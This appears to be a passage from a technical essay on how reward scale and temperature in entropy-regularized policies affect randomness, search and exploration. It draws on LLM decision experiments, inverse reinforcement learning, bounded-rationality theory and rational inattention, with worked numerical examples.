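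When Foster gave the models a random number generator, some used it much less as m rose. Gemma 4 used it in 98 percent of decisions at m = 2 but in 7 percent at m = 4 and 8. Gemini 3.8 Flash used it in every decision at m = 2 and in 38 percent at m = 8. The other four models still used it in most decisions at the higher values, although Qwen3.8's share fell from 96 to 62 percent. The decline fits the idea that a wider gap makes a model less likely to randomize, even though Row's equilibrium probability stayed the same.

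Other experiments with larger numbers in the prompt have had mixed results. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers multiplied the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The highest and lowest cooperation rates differed by 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 64 for Grok 4.20, and the models did not all change in the same direction. Much of the change happened at small scales, where the penalties were fractions, so it may partly reflect how the models handle unusual numbers.

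Han and colleagues also compared each ten-round game with four simple strategies, such as always cooperating. From the smallest to the largest scale, Gemini's average distance from the nearest strategy grew from 0.48 to 1.36 rounds, while Grok's shrank from 0.92 to 0.37. Claude and Qwen also moved away from the simple strategies, as did GPT, though its change was slight and uncertain. If larger penalties had acted like a larger reward scale, more models might have moved closer to the simple strategies, as Grok did. But this distance doesn't measure randomness directly, because a game that fits none of the four strategies may still follow a more complicated rule.

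In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), larger stakes made Qwen's choices about risk less consistent. On an index where 1 means that a set of choices fits some stable preference perfectly, Qwen scored 0.932 when the stakes were 10 times their original size, 0.899 at 100 times and 0.802 at 1,000 times. If higher stakes had only reduced random variation around a fixed preference, the score should have risen. By contrast, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models' decision patterns stayed qualitatively the same when the researchers multiplied all scores by a constant or added a constant to them.

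Adding a constant to every reward did change behavior in *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026). Three models repeatedly chose among three options with unknown rewards. The average rewards were 75, 50 and 25 in one version and −25, −50 and −75 in the other, each 100 lower. The models generally tried more options when the rewards were negative. An exponential policy that already knew the rewards would act identically in both versions. But these models had to discover the rewards, and an agent that has just lost 25 points may have good reason to try another option. In a separate test with rewards between −2 and 2, the sign clearly affected two of the models, but Austin and colleagues found no consistent effect of size.

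Higher stakes can also change which option a model prefers. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of a low and a high payoff, and looked for the sure amount at which each model switched between the two. Claude Opus 5 switched at about 5 percent below the gamble's average value when that value was $10, and at about 15 percent below when it was $10 million. Three other frontier models also became more cautious as the stakes rose, while Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick switched close to the average value at all stakes.

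For an exponential policy, this switching point does not depend on k/α. Suppose an agent values a gamble at 10 tokens. It takes a sure 11 tokens instead 73 percent of the time when k/α = 1 and 99.995 percent of the time when k/α = 10, but in both cases it is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 10 tokens. A more deterministic policy would switch more abruptly, but at the same point. Mikaelson and colleagues' results on stakes therefore show more caution, but not whether the choices became less random.

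One comparison by Mikaelson and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of a loss for failure. When the prompt said that a low outcome would cause a disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, rewording it shifted the switching point by 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 when the low outcome was just a smaller quantity. They suggest that a stated disaster leaves the model with a single defensible rule, which it then applies to every version of the question. However, there were only three cases of each kind, and the shifts measure differences between wordings, not between repeated answers to the same prompt.

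*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested models 30 times at each of three levels of risk in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Most models made consistent decisions. Grok 4's decisions varied more in the drone and triage tasks, particularly at moderate and high risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect if higher risk made choices more deterministic.

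### Why determinism does not reveal the strength of a goal

The optimal policy depends on the reward scale k and the temperature α only through their ratio, k/α. An agent with large rewards and a high temperature can therefore behave exactly like one with small rewards and a low temperature, and no amount of observation can distinguish the two. So an agent that always acts in the same way doesn't necessarily have large rewards, because its temperature may simply be low.

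Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer rewards from behavior, have to deal with this ambiguity. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, derive every reward function that could have produced a given policy π. In the notation used here, these are

R(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + f(s) − γ E[f(s′)],

where f can be almost any function of the state. The formula gives a definite scale only because they assume that α is known. If an agent chooses two actions 90 and 10 percent of the time in a single choice, its value gap is α log 9. That is 2.2 points at α = 1 and 220 points at α = 100.

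The function f adds a second ambiguity. If f is a constant c, every reward rises by (1 − γ)c and the policy stays the same, so in a task that never ends, an observer can't tell from behavior alone whether all the outcomes are excellent or all are terrible. Belomestny and colleagues add a mathematical criterion that selects one of the compatible reward functions. This gives researchers a well-defined quantity to estimate, but they still can't tell which rewards the agent actually received.

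For language models, the sampling temperature is a further complication. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a model's choice as the result of a utility for each option plus random noise, with the sampling temperature as the scale of the noise. If a finished model follows an exponential policy over single-token answers, and T is the sampling temperature, the log-odds of two answers are

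k(rᵢ − rⱼ)/(αT).

Someone who sees only the answers can't tell whether high determinism comes from large rewards, a low α or a low T. Even if they know T, they can infer only the ratio k/α, not k and α separately.

Even this ratio can be hard to measure. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) fits an exponential choice rule to language models' decisions in a repeated game. The estimates of determinism were practically at the fitting procedure's upper limit, about 5, so they could not distinguish the models.

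Models can also act deterministically without any prize. In another of Foster's tasks, which had no opponent, the models had to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, such as two thirds. Without a random number generator, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the more likely letter every time when the stated probabilities were unequal. Deterministic behavior is therefore not enough to show that a model is strongly motivated.

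Comparing one agent's choices is more informative, because k and α are the same for all of them. Assuming an exponential policy and a uniform reference, if the log-odds are 4 in one state and 1 in another, the value gap is four times as large in the first. An observer can also look for the agent's point of indifference. In the example with a quick and a reliable means, the agent chooses each half the time when the prize is 40 points, at any temperature. A 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning that prize is therefore worth as much to the agent as the time the quick means saves.

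## Does less random action mean less search for means?

An agent can examine many means and use only one. A robot that compares all three routes to the loading dock and then always takes the best has examined three means, but its effective number of means is 1. Policy entropy measures only the means an agent uses. How much the agent searches depends on the kind of search and the resources it requires.

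### Deliberation as a search

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, proposed that decision-makers with limited resources trade expected reward against the resources they use to process information. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) developed the idea further in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. In this account, the agent starts with a default policy and deliberates to reach a new one. Its objective is the familiar KL-regularized one, with the default policy as the reference, but the penalty represents the time, energy or computation that deliberation takes.

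To explain why this cost should be a KL divergence, Ortega and colleagues model deliberation as a random search. The agent draws points from a set until one lands in a target region. If the target takes up a share p of the set, this takes 1/p draws on average. They require the cost to vary continuously with p, to be higher for smaller targets, and to add up when the agent narrows its choice in stages. Only the logarithm of the expected number of draws, times a constant, satisfies all three conditions. A search that takes 16 draws on average therefore has twice the cost of one that takes 4. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) similarly reports that if deciding in several steps has the same total cost as deciding in one, the cost must be the relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence.

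The theory also comes with a procedure, rejection sampling, that produces the exponential policy without comparing all the means. The agent draws means i at random from the reference policy, checks its reward, and accepts it with probability

exp( k(rᵢ − r_max)/α ),

where r_max is the highest reward available. If it rejects the means, it draws again. (Ortega and colleagues use the letter α for the inverse temperature, which is k/α here.) Each draw ends the search at means i with probability π_ref(i) exp(k(rᵢ − r_max)/α). The accepted means therefore follow the exponential policy exactly.

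The expected number of draws is

1 / Σ π_ref(i) exp( k(rᵢ − r_max)/α ).

As k grows, every term in the sum shrinks except those for the best means, so the number of draws rises. The table shows this for the four means worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, with α = 1 and a uniform reference.

| k | Expected draws | Different means examined | Effective number of means used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.75 |
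| 5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.33 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.00 |

The agent can draw the same means twice, so it examines fewer different means than it makes draws. As the rewards grow, it examines more means but uses fewer. At k = 1 its choices are random because it accepts almost anything it draws and so hardly searches.

Ortega and colleagues simulated this search with a million policies, whose rewards were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The number of draws rose roughly in proportion to k/α, while the reward rose by less and less. By the formula above, about 200 draws are enough for an average reward of 0.99 when k/α = 100. Doubling k/α doubles the draws but raises the average only to 0.995. The number of policies does not matter as long as the distribution of rewards stays the same.

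The amount of search also depends on what the agent already knows. If its default policy picks the best of the four means 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time, it needs only 1.03 draws at k = 20. The resulting policy is almost deterministic, although the agent has hardly searched. But an agent that doesn't know the highest available reward may search too long. If it sets r_max to 1.1 instead of 1.0 at k = 20, it needs 26 draws instead of 3.5 to reach the same policy.

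Multiplying the rewards leads to more search only if the agent has the resources for it. Ortega and colleagues argue that an agent can't fully account for the resources its own thinking uses, because working out how long to think also takes thought, and so on endlessly. They instead picture an agent that deliberates until it is interrupted. According to *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), such an agent appears to an outside observer to optimize the regularized objective. But if the interruption comes after the same average number of draws regardless of the size of the rewards, k/α has to stay the same too. Larger rewards then change neither the search nor the policy, much as with an entropy target.

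### When the agent also chooses its default

So far, the default policy has been fixed. In rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced, the agent chooses its default as well. It does not know which situation it is in, and it can find out more at a cost proportional to the information it gains. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that the best policy is

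π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a) exp( k r(s, a)/α ),

where s is the situation and π₀(a) is how often the agent chooses a on average over all situations. If all the payoffs increase while information costs the same, the agent gathers more information because more is at stake.

An optimized default, unlike a fixed uniform one, can rule out some means, and the agent then never uses them in any situation, as *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) explains. The remaining means form the agent's consideration set. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, work out which means belong to this set. In their simplest case, exactly one of the means is good.

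Suppose a tool is in one of three cupboards, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The agent earns k points if it opens the right one and nothing otherwise. It can open only one, but it can look for clues first, at a cost of α = 1 per nat of information. With the cupboards ranked from most to least likely and μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ as their probabilities, cupboard number K belongs to the set if

μ_K > (μ₁ + … + μ_K) / (K − 1 + exp(k/α)).

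The second cupboard enters the set at k = log 2, or about 0.69, and the third at k = log 8, or about 2.08.

| k | How often the agent opens each cupboard | Effective number overall | Effective number for a given location | Chance of finding the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60% |
| 1 | 86%, 14%, 0% | 1.50 | 1.43 | 66% |
| 3 | 64%, 29%, 6% | 2.27 | 1.33 | 91% |
| 10 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 2.45 | 1.00 | 99.99% |

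At k = 0.5 clues are not worth their cost, so the agent always opens the most likely cupboard. At k = 10 it almost always finds out where the tool is and opens that cupboard. Its choice for a given location is nearly deterministic at both values, but it searches and uses all three cupboards only at k = 10. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) finds the same tendency for a wider family of information costs in a choice between two actions. The agent stops considering the less promising action sooner when attention costs more.

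Larger rewards bring more means into use here because different means are best in different situations. Matějka and McKay show that the agent never chooses a means that is worse than another in every situation. The four means in the earlier example have known, fixed values, so an agent that could choose its own default would put all of the default's probability on the best one. It would then always pick that means, at any reward scale, and incur no penalty. Such an agent would also treat duplicate actions as one, so the second button on the yard gate would not make the parcel robot enter the yard more often.

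Even when the best means varies, the consideration set does not always grow with the stakes. Caplin and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option of known value and several risky ones. When information is very hard to get, the agent can take the safe option without learning anything. When it is very easy to get, the agent takes the safe option only if all the risky ones turn out badly. In between, the agent chooses only among the risky ones. Since scaling up all payoffs has the same effect as making information easier to get, raising the stakes can remove the safe option from the set, and raising them further can bring it back.

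Reinforcement learning can also use an optimized default. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) trains agents whose default is the same in every state but adapts along with the policy. In *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems*, Enami and Kashima (2025) study how temperature affects randomness in this setting. They derive conditions under which the best policy responds to the state with some randomness, and others under which it is deterministic and ignores the state.

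A one-step example shows both cases. Suppose an agent can observe a target x, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It picks a number a and earns −k(a − x)², with α = 1. With an optimized Gaussian default, the agent always picks 0 as long as k is at most 0.5, because following the target would add more penalty than reward. Above 0.5, it follows the target with some noise. The noise's standard deviation rises to 0.5 at k = 1, then falls to 0.3 at k = 5 and 0.1 at k = 50. Under an ordinary entropy bonus, increasing k would reduce the noise at every value of k.

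### Trying new means during training

Rejection sampling assumes that the agent can check what a means is worth without using it. An agent in training usually has to try a means to find out. If it chooses its actions with the exponential policy, a larger reward scale makes it less likely to try means that currently look worse.

Suppose an agent knows a means worth 0.5 and has never tried another, which is worth 1.0 but which it estimates at 0. If α = 1 and rewards are multiplied by k, it tries the new means with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5k)) on each attempt. On average, it takes 2.6 attempts to try the new means for the first time at k = 1, 13 at k = 5 and about 22,000 at k = 20. Soft actor-critic's poor walking performance at large reward scales fits this pattern.

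A larger reward scale k therefore justifies more search when the agent can inspect means before acting. But it reduces search when the agent can discover a means only by choosing it at random, because it makes the agent's choices less random.

### Planned exploration

An agent can explore without acting randomly. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with beliefs about how good each means might be and picks the plan with the highest expected total reward, accounting for what it would learn along the way. It deliberately tries an unfamiliar means if it expects the information to increase later reward by more than the reward it gives up to get it. As with any agent that maximizes only reward, multiplying all rewards, including negative ones, by a positive constant k doesn't change the best plan or the exploration it includes.

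This changes if the prize grows but the cost of searching does not. Suppose the values of the means are spread evenly between 0 and V, each inspection costs c, and the agent can stop at any time and keep the best means found. If the best so far is worth z, another inspection improves on it by (V − z)²/(2V) on average. The agent should stop once this gain is no larger than c, which happens when z reaches

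V − √(2Vc).

As long as c is at most V/2, the expected number of inspections is √(V/(2c)).

With V = 1 and c = 0.02, the agent inspects 5 means on average and stops once it finds one worth at least 0.8. If V and c both grow tenfold, it still inspects 5 on average. If only V grows tenfold, it inspects about 16 and stops only when it finds one worth at least 94 percent of the maximum. In all three cases it then uses a single means every time, so its final behavior is equally deterministic.

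If inspections are free but take time, and the agent discounts later rewards, increasing the prize V has no effect on the search. A larger prize increases the gain from finding a better means and the loss from waiting for it in the same proportion.

Real agents can only approximate this kind of planning. Ortega and colleagues point out that no efficient algorithm is known for finding the exact optimal policy in an unknown environment. How a practical system approximates ideal planning therefore determines whether its exploration depends on the reward scale.

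### Randomness as a hedge against the wrong reward

Eysenbach and Levine offer another reason for an agent to stay random even after it has finished learning. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, they prove that the entropy objective is equivalent to preparing for the worst case when the reward is uncertain. The agent picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the actual reward from the set

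k r(a) − α log q(a),

where q can be any probability distribution over the actions. Averaged over the agent's policy π, the second term equals α times the entropy of π plus α times the divergence D(π‖q). The adversary minimizes it by setting q = π, which leaves exactly the entropy bonus.

In the paper's example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1, with k = α = 1. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary can limit it to 2 points. If the agent takes the first action 73 percent of the time and the second 27 percent, as the exponential policy does, it averages at least 2.31 points whatever the adversary does.

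Dividing the adversary's rewards by k gives r(a) − (α/k) log q(a), so the possible errors in the reward, measured in the original units, shrink as k grows. A tenfold increase in k makes the agent pick the first action 99.995 percent of the time. This is the right response if the reward grows while the uncertainty about it stays the same size in points. But higher stakes often increase both the reward and the uncertainty. If a designer is unsure whether a repair saves 1 hour or 2, and every hour becomes ten times as valuable, the uncertainty also becomes ten times as large. The temperature α should then grow tenfold too, and the agent should keep picking the first action 73 percent of the time.

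The theorem covers only this form of uncertainty. With a finite number of actions, −log q(a) is never negative, so the adversary can only add bonuses of different sizes to the stated rewards. A designer who worries that one action might be far worse than it seems would need a different set of possible rewards.

The paper's second result concerns an agent that doesn't know which task it has to solve and keeps trying until it succeeds. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar with probability 0.1. The agent looks into one jar per attempt and follows the same policy each time. If it looks into jar i with probability πᵢ, it needs 1/πᵢ attempts on average when the cookie is there. The overall average is lowest when each πᵢ is proportional to the square root of the probability that the cookie is in jar i. Here that means looking left 75 percent of the time,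 which takes 1.6 attempts on average. Looking left 90 percent of the time would take 2, and always looking left might never succeed.

An entropy-regularized agent follows this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of its probability and k = α = 1. At k = 4, it looks left almost 99 percent of the time and needs about 9 attempts on average to find the cookie. At k = 10, it needs about 5,900. A more valuable cookie would not justify this change, because it makes every failed attempt proportionally worse and so leaves the best policy, which depends on the agent's beliefs about where the cookie is, the same.

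In simulations with five actions and ten random problems for each result, the entropy-regularized agent converged to the best policy both for the hidden task and against the adversary. The cookie argument assumes that the agent can't use its memory. An agent that remembered its first attempt would look left and then right, without any randomness, and need only 1.1 attempts on average.

### Does the entropy bonus measure a real cost?

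The deliberation theory applies to a trained agent only if the regularizer corresponds to resources the agent actually uses, and in most systems it does not. A neural network of a given size does the same amount of computation to produce a 50/50 policy as a 99/1 policy. Neither tuning the temperature by hand nor setting an entropy target measures the resources needed to examine another means.

How researchers evaluate these agents also suggests that the bonus is a training device. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* objects that many papers train a random policy and then test its deterministic version, as in the 2018 evaluations of soft actor-critic. Under the deliberation theory, this switch should require extra computation. Ortega and colleagues say that an agent that always picks the most likely action, instead of sampling from its policy, violates its own information constraint.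 In practice, the agent takes the mean action without extra computation.

The KL penalty does not measure how much a language model searches either. A model can do more computation by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, but if its policy matches the reference policy exactly, the penalty is zero however long the reasoning is. A model that has learned to give one answer immediately may incur a large penalty without examining any alternatives.

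The theory fits better when a system draws candidate answers from a reference model and checks them one at a time until it accepts one. If such a system used the acceptance rule above with a fixed α, scaling up the rewards would make it check more candidates and vary its final answers less.
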